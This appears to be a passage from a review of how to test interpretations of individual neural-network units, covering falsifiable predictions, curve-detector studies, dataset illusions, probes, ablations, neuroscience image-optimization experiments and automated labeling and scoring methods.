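Training a network on shuffled labels can test the claim that channel 88 learned to detect fur because the network had to name dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks this way, and the networks memorized more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If fur-like pictures were just as common in such a network, the need to name breeds correctly couldn't be the reason for them.

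## What evidence would confirm one particular interpretation?

To test whether channel 88 responds to fur or to dog faces, a researcher needs images on which the two labels imply different activations, and has to say in advance which result would count against which label. A comparison with random networks can't settle this question.

### From a label to a prediction that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. They say that looking through visualizations can work like a Rorschach test, reinforcing what the researcher already believes. They ask researchers to make claims that some possible result would contradict, and they show how to reach such a claim by improving a bad hypothesis in steps.

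"Neurons selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks function" is a bad hypothesis because no result could contradict it, since nobody has said what being the foundation involves. A slightly better version is that networks should contain selective neurons if selectivity matters. That could turn out false, but a few such neurons may exist by chance even if selectivity doesn't matter. The next version is that removing selective neurons should lower the network's accuracy, which an experiment can test.

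The final version of the hypothesis also predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. A rival hypothesis is that the network spreads its representation of curves over many neurons. If so, silencing a weighted combination of neurons should lower accuracy more than silencing single ones.

For channel 88, the same steps might look like this:

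| Strength | Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Channel 88 helps the network understand dogs | Nothing in particular |
| Weak | Some dog faces strongly activate channel 88 | Very little, since a few dog faces will activate most channels |
| Average | Dog faces activate channel 88 more than other photographs do | Equal activation, though a fur detector would pass as well |
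| Strong | Dog faces without visible fur keep at least half of their activation, and fur without a face stays below a quarter | A rug that activates the channel as much as a spaniel does |

The half and the quarter are arbitrary, but the researcher has to set them before measuring anything. Leavitt and Morcos's examples are about what a network uses its neurons for, whereas "detects dog faces" is primarily a claim about what activates the channel. Either kind of claim can be true without the other, so they need separate tests.

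*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to confirm an interpretation. It studies ten channels in an early layer of GoogLeNet, each of which seemed to respond to curves in one orientation. It divides this interpretation into separate claims: that curves themselves cause the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany them; that many kinds of curve do so, whatever their colour or texture; that nothing unrelated does; and that the ten channels together cover every orientation.

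Curves were chosen because anyone can draw one and because the layer that detects them is close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back. This makes curves an unusually easy case, so success with them is weak evidence of how often interpretations of deeper units are right.

### Photographs from the whole range of activations

The easiest test is to look beyond the images that activate a channel most. Suppose 95 of the 100 photographs that most activate channel 88 show dog faces. Of the next 1,900, all of which reach at least half of the maximum activation, only 505 (27%) do. A researcher who looked only at the top 100 and expected the rest to show dog faces too would be wrong about nearly three quarters of them.

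The label still has some support. If dog faces make up 3% of the whole collection, they are ten times as common among these 2,000 photographs, at 30%. But if 1,800 of the 2,000 show fur of some kind, "fur" describes the channel better. Dogs may rank highest only because people photograph them close up, so their fur fills the frame.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to do this check, because most photographs barely activate a unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, instead divided the range of activations from zero to the maximum into ten equal intervals and drew examples from each. These examples show how the content changes with the activation, but not how common each kind of content is. Suppose the top interval holds 30 photographs and the bottom one 9,000, and the researcher looks at 20 from each. If fur appears in all 20 from the top and one of the 20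 from the bottom, it appears in 21 of the 40, or about half. Weighted by the number of photographs in each interval, the figure is about 5%.

Cammarata and colleagues ran this test on one of the ten channels, unit 379, which was active in only 11% of cases. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, drawn evenly from across the unit's range, without seeing the activations. Crops with strong activations nearly always contained a curve in the expected orientation. Crops with weaker activations had curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative totals, which the network replaces with zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from that orientation. This last result is good evidence because it would be hard to explain if the unit responded to some round object.

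Strong activations are very rare, however. After the researchers allowed for how common each activation level is, most of the crops labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. They therefore weighted each activation level by how often it occurs. Suppose 100 photographs have an activation of 10 and another ten have an activation of 150. The ten make up about 9% of the active photographs but 60% of the total activation (1,500 of 2,500). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation.

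That leaves 45% for images labelled as something else. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this 45% to labelling errors and noise, partly because they found faint curves in many of the images when they visualized what in the previous layer had activated the unit. This explanation is weaker than it looks because the units that feed unit 379 mostly respond to lines and smaller curves, so a picture made from them may well contain curves whatever the photograph shows. The person who labelled the crops also knew the hypothesis, and after looking at hundreds of curves he had trouble telling faint ones from afterimages. A second person labelling the same crops would have shown how much of the 45% was error.

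### When exemplars from one dataset mislead

Looking at the whole range doesn't help if the collection of examples is too narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) identified the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each collection would support a confident but unrelated label for the same neuron.

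Two annotators then looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they strongly activated a neuron or a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of neurons). Both found a pattern in 14% of the randomly chosen sets and 80% of the sets for neurons, so they weren't just reading patterns into any set they saw. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions. Across the four text collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

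Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations and so form clusters, and each collection occupies its own region. In any direction, the most extreme sentences of one collection tend to come from the same cluster and therefore resemble each other. Annotators see a real pattern, but it belongs to the cluster rather than to the direction. Testing a second collection exposes this mistake, while adding annotators would only produce firmer agreement on the same pattern.

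They did find some trends that held across collections. In about 27% of the word-neuron pairs they examined in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. So some directions seem to carry a consistent meaning, although the top ten sentences may not reveal it.

Image datasets can mislead in a similar way. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a fur detector's top exemplars there would probably be dogs. In photographs of living rooms, they might be rugs and blankets. Someone who wants to call channel 88 a dog detector should look at its top exemplars in both sets of images.

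### The feature without its usual surroundings

Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks. A clock detector and a curve detector would both respond strongly to these photographs, so telling the two apart requires photographs that contain either a clock or the right curve, but not both.

Work on concept probes shows how much surroundings matter. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to tell photographs that contain a concept from those that don't. Its weights define a direction, and researchers usually name that direction after the concept if the probe is accurate. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tests whether accuracy justifies the name.

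Researchers trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without for each. They then trained a second probe for each object to pick out photographs that the first had wrongly accepted as containing it. The second "horse" probe therefore learned from no photographs of horses. On new photographs, the first probes correctly judged whether the object was present 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

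The two probes had also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

Scenery may not account for all of the 74%. The wrongly accepted photographs may include cows as well as empty pastures, and cows share many features with horses. A more direct test of scenery replaced the background of each test photograph with a random image, and accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Probes trained to match the object's outline did much worse on ordinary photographs, at 63%, but slightly better on the altered ones, at 59%. Ranking the probes by accuracy on ordinary photographs would therefore have placed those most dependent on background at the top.

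The altered photographs look unnatural, which may have lowered all the scores, but that wouldn't easily explain why the order reversed. Feature visualization had suggested the problem before the altered photographs confirmed it, because the synthetic picture for the "car" probe contained what looked like vegetation and road.

### Stimuli that vary one property

With drawn stimuli, a researcher can change one property of an object and hold the others fixed. Changing the background doesn't separate these properties, since a dog's face still comes with fur, eyes and a snout.

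Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of many orientations and radii. The best ones raised their units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, even though the drawings contained no objects. Each unit's activation peaked near the orientation shown in its feature visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. When the researchers rotated photographs, one channel's activation gradually fell as its neighbour's rose, which they expected from channels that are rotated copies of each other.

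These units might still be responding to any edge with the right orientation, since a curve contains such edges. The researchers tested this with angles made of two straight lines. An angle activated a unit when one of its lines matched the slope of the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly when both lines roughly followed that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the maximum activation rose at each stage. The units therefore respond more strongly to curves than to corners, but they also respond somewhat to straight edges, so it is more accurate to say that they prefer curves in a particular orientation than that they detect curves.

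In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The interpretation therefore describes the overall pattern well but can fail badly for a particular image.

Fur is harder to draw than a curve, but the same logic works with four groups of images. Suppose channel 88 has these average activations:

| | Fur | No fur |
|---|---|---|
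| Dog face | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| No dog face | 7.2 | 0.6 |

Adding fur raises the activation by about 6.5 whether or not there is a face, and adding a face raises it by less than 1. The channel responds to fur. If only the images with both had scored highly, "furry faces" would have been the right label, and testing fur and faces one at a time would have missed it. (Covering part of a photograph, as in the crowdworkers' prediction task, is a rougher way of doing this.)

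### Reading the weights and rebuilding the unit

Every test so far covers only the images that someone thought to try. The weights that feed a unit determine its response to all images, so inspecting them can reveal a cause of activation that nobody tested.

An earlier unit raises a later unit's total if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In GoogLeNet, the layer before the ten curve channels contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues looked at the five-by-five grid of weights connecting one of these to a later curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights lay along a curve, surrounded by small negative or near-zero weights. For an earlier detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve were negative. The later unit thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that point the right way at each position.

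This reading is persuasive because researchers didn't optimize the weights to look like anything. But Olah and colleagues admit that many smaller weights have no known role, and together these could add up to a second cause of activation. The grids also combine two successive layers and leave out the step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. The reading also depends on the labels of the earlier units, since the same weights would mean something else if those units responded to something other than small curves.

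Olah and colleagues point out that this kind of account is falsifiable, because someone who understands the connections should be able to predict the effect of editing them. For instance, swapping the weights from the two opposing detectors should make the later unit respond to curves that face the other way.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues went further by setting the weights of a small replacement network by hand, using only their account of how curve detection works. In that account, simple edge filters combine into lines and small curves, which combine into larger curves. The network has around 50,000 weights, but setting them by hand was manageable because many of its units are rotated copies of each other. Across a range of radii and orientations, its responses to drawn curves were close to those of the original units.

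Someone who had only read an algorithm into the weights would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The result shows that the proposed algorithm can detect drawn curves, though another algorithm might too. The copy is less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture, so the hand-set weights leave out part of what the network learned. Comparing the two on photographs would be a harder test, and it would help explain the 45% of unit 379's activation that the hand labels did not account for.

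*Curve Detectors* noted two large gaps in the orientations that the ten channels cover and suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations, help to fill them. Gorton later trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found more curve detectors in the gaps, each spread over several channels. One double-curve unit split mostly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder harder to use few features at a time. The unit therefore probably combined two separate features. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey.

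None of this overturns the interpretation that unit 379 responds preferentially to curves, but it suggests that looking at single channels was the wrong way to find the whole family. It is also unclear why curve detectors respond more when small lines stick out at right angles from the curve, an effect visible in the detectors' synthetic pictures. Cammarata and colleagues offer several explanations, including the spokes of wheels and the marks around a clock face, but don't favour any of them.

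### Removing or amplifying the unit

An accurate label doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Researchers can test this directly by setting the unit's activation to zero, or raising it, and measuring how the output changes. If channel 88 detects fur and the network relies on it, removing the channel should lower accuracy on furry animals more than on vehicles, and more than removing a random channel would.

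If removing a neuron has little effect, the result is hard to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron in a language model that seemed to encode whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the model still classified sentiment almost as well, presumably because other neurons carried the same information. Removal also can't show whether the network needed to learn the neuron, because it only tests a network that had the neuron throughout training.

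Positive results can mislead too. When Flovik suppressed a "church" feature in a classifier, the classifier's accuracy on churches dropped almost to zero, while its accuracy on other classes barely changed. This shows that the classifier relies on the feature to recognize churches. But Flovik had chosen the feature because it was the most active one for churches in the layer just before the output, so labels such as "steeples" or "stone walls" would have passed the same test.

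A second feature seemed to respond to towers and was active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, hardly affected accuracy on churches, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik suggests that churches have other cues, such as stained glass, and that recognizing older, column-shaped pumps depends more on the tower feature. This explanation may be right, but it came after the result. The feature might instead respond to column-shaped pumps and only incidentally to towers. Photographs that show only the tower of a church would help decide, because suppressing the feature should lower accuracy on them if Flovik is right.

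An intervention can also give the expected result when the direction is only partly right. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shifted ResNet-50's activations along their "dog" directions, which raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. But their probes had done badly when the backgrounds changed. Shifting activations along a direction that mixes dogs with lawns still raises the scores of dog breeds.

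*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal methods come closer than most to Leavitt and Morcos's standard but are still structurally limited. It asks for a stable unit to intervene on, effects that researchers can predict, and clear criteria for success or failure. The tower experiment lacked such criteria, since nobody had said beforehand how much accuracy on churches should fall.

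### Showing the picture to real neurons

Neuroscientists can't compute a gradient through a living brain, but they can make a picture that should activate a neuron and then show it to the animal.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most*, recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice viewing 5,000 photographs. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses and generated pictures by activation maximization on the network's simulated neurons. Over the following days, they showed these pictures to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

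This tested the standard account, that neurons in this area respond best to edges in particular orientations or to small striped patches called Gabor patterns. If that is right, the best Gabor pattern for a neuron should activate it about as strongly as any other picture can. But in one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more to the optimized picture. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them, and only two neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor pattern. The optimized pictures contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes.

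The researchers also found the best match for each neuron among 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same size and adjusted to the same contrast. The optimized picture produced a stronger response than the best photograph in 114 of the 150 neurons, and the difference was significant in 52 of them. In the simulations, only 1.6% of photographs produced more than half the activation of the optimized picture. But the best photographs closely resembled the optimized pictures, so the neurons weren't responding to some pattern foreign to natural scenes.

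These neurons were among the most reliable and predictable, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The experiment confirmed the pictures but not a new label for any neuron. To show that a neuron responds to corners, the researchers would still have to vary the corners. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses the same loop to study which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, which is a step toward such a test.

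In monkey experiments, researchers have optimized images using a neuron's actual responses instead of a model of the neuron. XDream, which Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated on artificial units, uses a generator to make images and a genetic algorithm to improve them. In the monkey experiments, the images that activate a neuron most are the starting point for the next batch. This avoids errors from simulating the neuron, but the generator biases the images toward the kinds it tends to produce.

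Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, show how much the choice of image generator can change the picture. They used the responses of the same neurons to guide two generators, one that makes textures and one that makes realistic objects. At one site in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both images activated the site equally, but someone who had seen only the second might have concluded that the site represents birds.

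Wang and Ponce conclude that the site responded to something the pictures shared, such as the curved edge along the bird's neck. Across all their experiments, pictures from the same site were only slightly more alike than pictures from different sites (average similarity of 0.414 versus 0.397). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to show that a shared shape explains each pair.

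The same doubt applies to "face cells", neurons in monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects. Comparing faces with chairs and hands can't show that such a neuron responds to faces as such, because faces also differ from chairs in outline, colour and the arrangement of dark spots. Wang and Ponce note that when researchers use a wide range of images, one neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A better test would use images that keep the outline and the spots but don't look like faces to people. If those images activate a face cell as strongly as portraits do, the label "face" is wrong.

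## Can software replace the human viewer?

Most of the checks so far need people to look at pictures, which is expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet, a small network, would cost $25,000. A year later, they estimated that doing the same for 835 networks, with more than 70 million units in total, would cost over a billion dollars. They used software instead, which took less than an hour per network on average on one graphics processor. Other programs now write interpretations too, or score those written by people and programs.

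### Predicting how well people would do

In an early test, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic quality scores for explanations with experiments on people and found that the scores did not represent what mattered to people.

In 2023 Klindt and colleagues proposed an "interpretability index" in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. A program finds the five images that activate a unit most, compares every pair, and averages the similarities. If the five images look alike, a person will probably see what they share. The main similarity measure, LPIPS, runs both images in a pair through an image classifier and compares their activations in several layers.

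Klindt and colleagues checked this measure against people by having a program do the forced-choice task. The program picked whichever query photograph most resembled one of the nine strongly activating references. Its choices agreed most with people's in the early layers of ResNet-50, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore did most of their further work on an early layer, which is a serious restriction because disputes about dog faces mostly concern later layers.

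The index also gives a high score to any unit whose top images resemble each other, whatever the reason. Top examples can easily share a theme, as they did for random directions in BERT.

The "machine interpretability score" of Zimmermann and colleagues follows the forced-choice task more closely. For each trial, the program takes the same references and query photographs that a person would see. It computes each query's average similarity to the strong references and subtracts its average similarity to the weak ones. This gives Δ⁺ for the query that really activates the unit and Δ⁻ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

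p = σ(α · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. If the strong query has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, Δ⁺ is 0.30. If the weak query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, Δ⁻ is −0.10. With α at 6.25, p is σ(2.5), or about 0.92. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. (The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying by that could never produce a probability above 0.66, so the program presumably divides by it, which amounts to multiplying by 6.25.)

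The similarities come from DreamSim, which combines several image networks that its developers adjusted to match people's judgments of which images look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues chose α using human results for 5% of the units in the 2023 dataset. They then compared the scores with people's accuracy:

| What they compared | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Network averages, natural exemplars | 0.98 |
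| Network averages, feature visualizations | 0.95 |
| Single units, natural exemplars | 0.80 |
| Single units that nobody had tested before, natural exemplars | 0.85 |

The correlation of 0.80 is about as high as it could be. Each unit's human score is based on roughly 30 answers, and the noise in those answers would limit even an ideal measure to about 0.82. The choice of similarity measure hardly affected the network averages, but replacing DreamSim with LPIPS lowered the correlation for single units to about 0.5.

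The last row is the best evidence, because the predictions were made before people were tested. The program picked the 42 units it scored highest and the 42 it scored lowest in each of two networks, and 236 people then did the task. They found the first group easy and the second hard, with accuracies close to the predicted ones. The 0.85 correlation is somewhat inflated, since a sample of extremes tends to give a higher correlation than a random one.

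For feature visualizations, the paper reports the correlation only for network averages. It is still unclear whether the score can identify the individual units whose synthetic pictures people will understand.

GoogLeNet scored highest for interpretability of all 835 networks, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and sparse-autoencoder features. In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, GPT-5.4 rated DINOv3's dictionary features much clearer than its neurons. The networks and tasks differed, so both results may be right, but a researcher who had run only one of these programs would have been confident in its answer.

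A high score predicts that people will choose the right photograph, but they can do so by elimination or with a false interpretation.

### Programs that write the interpretation

Some programs describe what a unit responds to instead of only giving it a score. The first, such as Network Dissection, compared the places where a unit was active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, so they could use only labels already in the dataset. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match the photographs that activate a unit most to a long list of candidate labels. Describe-and-Dissect captions the regions where the unit is most active and uses a language model to summarize the captions. MAIA gives a language model tools to select, generate and edit images, so that it can run its own small experiments.

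*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler loop. The program starts with a list of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones, each with its score. From this list, a small language model proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the top three, and the program scores that too. The highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label. For one neuron, the label went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", with "physical exercise" as the broader concept.

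The loop has an advantage over captioning a fixed set of photographs, because low activation can count against a proposed concept. But it is still activation maximization, with words in place of pixels, so it returns the concept with the highest average activation. That concept may poorly describe the other things that activate the unit. The image generator also adds its own scenery, so "spaniel" may score well for a grass detector because the generated spaniels are on grass.

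### Scores that fail simple tests

A program that labels thousands of units needs another program to grade the labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. One model writes a description of a feature from the text that activates it, a prediction task tests the description, and the results for all features are combined into an overall score. In the original version of the test, GPT-4 predicted the activations from the description. A later system, Delphi, cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by using openly available models.

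For images, *CoSy* generates pictures from the label and compares the unit's activations on them with those on a control set of photographs. Its main score, the AUC, is calculated by pairing every generated picture with every control photograph and finding the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more. A useless label should get about 0.5. *CoSy* tests the score on output units, whose correct labels are known. On ResNet-18, correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47.

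So the AUC can separate a correct label from an unrelated one, but mistaken interpretations are rarely that far off. Suppose channel 88 responds only to fur, and a fifth of the control photographs contain some. A generated picture of a spaniel will activate the channel more than nearly all of the furless controls and about half of the furry ones, which gives an AUC of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Generated pictures for the label "fur" will also get about 0.9. The procedure doesn't lower the score of "spaniel" for leaving out other furry things, such as rugs and cats.

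*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checks 18 scores for this kind of failure with two tests. Both start with the images that fit a unit's best label. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of these images, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every version of the tests.

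| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of strongly activating images that fit the label | Misses labels that are too broad |
| Precision | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit strongly | Misses labels that are too narrow |
| AUC as *CoSy* computes it | How often images fitting the label beat the others | Misses labels that are too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the label minus average without it | Misses labels that are too narrow |
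| Accuracy | Share of images on which label and unit agree | Fails both tests |
| Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, AUPRC | Various measures of overlap | Passes both tests |

Recall is probably the most familiar of these in practice. Researchers measure it when they show people a unit's top photographs and ask whether the label fits. "Animal" fits every photograph that activates a dog detector, so that label has perfect recall. Recall did not decrease for any unit in the extra-labels test.

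Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 photographs. A label that covers only five of them still agrees with the unit on 99.95% of the collection, and one that covers all ten plus ten others agrees on 99.9%, so accuracy barely drops in either case. F1 combines precision and recall and ignores the photographs that neither activate the unit nor fit the label, so it falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

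The choice of images matters as much as the formula. Language-model researchers often save money by testing a description on a mixture of strongly activating and random examples. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples, but with this mixture the score fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. Generated images cause the opposite problem. Researchers know that a picture made from the prompt "spaniel" shows a spaniel, but not which other images fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that this restricts researchers to scores that favour narrow descriptions.

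They also tried the scores on units with known labels and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, while the mean activation difference reached 0.70 and recall 0.67. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and they assume the image labels are correct. If the software mislabels which photographs contain fur, even a good formula will compare the unit with the wrong list.

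LINE's labels did well on one measure and poorly on another. Their average AUC on *CoSy* was 0.95, as might be expected, since LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit and *CoSy* rewards much the same thing. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between each neuron's activation on real images and how well the images fit its label, as judged by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The average correlations for the six networks were only about 0.03 to 0.08. SigLIP's errors may be part of the reason, because errors about a rare concept can easily hide a correlation. Even so, LINE had the highest AUC for all six networks, while Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation for the two trained on photographs of places.

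### Can software project?

A program has no stake in the result and no knowledge of earlier papers about channel 88, but it can still pick up human biases from its training data. MILAN learned to describe units from human labels, CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and DreamSim's developers adjusted it to human judgments. If people call every brown, furry texture a dog, a program trained on their captions will probably do the same.

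The machine interpretability score is designed to agree with people. If people reliably see a pattern that the unit doesn't respond to, a perfect version of the score would predict that they see it. Its correlation of 0.80 with human results therefore can't show that it avoids human mistakes.

Software sometimes reads more meaning into a feature than the network learned in training. In an experiment by Heap and colleagues, a language model described the "Fest" feature of a network with random weights as representing proper nouns and surnames.

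Networks can also respond to illusory faces. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) studied pareidolia, or seeing a face in an object such as a bell pepper or a coffee cup. They trained five networks with the same architecture on different combinations of tasks, such as naming objects and recognizing individual people. None of the training was meant to teach the networks about illusory faces. They showed each network 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces, 32 of similar objects without them, and 32 of real faces.

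For every layer, the researchers measured how strongly the network grouped the illusory faces with the real ones, controlling for how strongly it grouped them with objects. This partial correlation rose to 0.31 in a late layer of the network trained only to name objects, but never exceeded 0.12 in the one trained only to recognize people. So a network can treat a face-like pepper as somewhat like a face without being trained to recognize faces, though many of its training photographs did contain them.

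Gupta and Dobs also covered parts of each picture to find which pixels supported the answer "face". In the network trained both to name objects and to recognize people, an average of 72% of the pixels in the "eyes" supported that answer, compared with 42% in the network trained only on objects. They conclude that networks use facial features as humans do only when trained on both tasks. That holds for the eyes, but three of the other networks also relied on the "mouth" when the answer was "face".

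In the later layers of all five networks, however, the illusory faces were closer to objects than to real faces, as they were in recordings of human brain activity. Part of their similarity to real faces came from simple visual properties, and the similarity shrank when the researchers controlled for those properties. The networks were image classifiers tested on photographs, so the study doesn't show how often a vision-language model would report a face in a feature visualization.

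But it complicates the idea of projection, because the network under study may be responding to the same two dark spots above a blob that a viewer sees as a face. "Face-like pattern" could then correctly describe the unit, and "detects faces" would be wrong mainly because it leaves out the peppers. Measuring the unit's activation on photographs of all three kinds would settle the question, whichever viewer proposed the label.

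The controls with random networks and mismatched pairs can measure how much a program, like a person, reads into visualizations, but only if the program can answer "no clear meaning". LINE cannot, because it always returns its highest-scoring concept, even if every concept on the list scored badly.

### What automation does solve

Software makes large controls practical. A program can label the 600 pictures from twenty random copies of a network in an afternoon. It can also label every unit in a layer, so that nobody selects only the striking ones. And it can test each label on photographs from the whole range of activations.

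Blinding is easier too. The researcher can start a new session for every picture, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and can withhold the layer, the network and the expected label. The instructions still need care, because asking the model which object a neuron detects implies that the neuron detects an object.

Repeatability depends on the program. A similarity score gives the same result for the same images. LINE's language model picks its words partly at random and its image generator starts from random noise, so two runs can produce different labels. Researchers should fix and publish the random seeds, prompts and exact model versions, and report how often repeated runs agree. Repeated runs of one model don't count as independent viewers, and two models trained on the same captions may share mistakes, as people do.

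When software can compute the scores, researchers may also be tempted to train networks to raise them. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to use their measure this way, but they warn that it could produce networks that score very well and are still hard for people to understand. The correlations with human results come from networks that were not trained to raise the score, so researchers who train one to do so would need to test it with people again.
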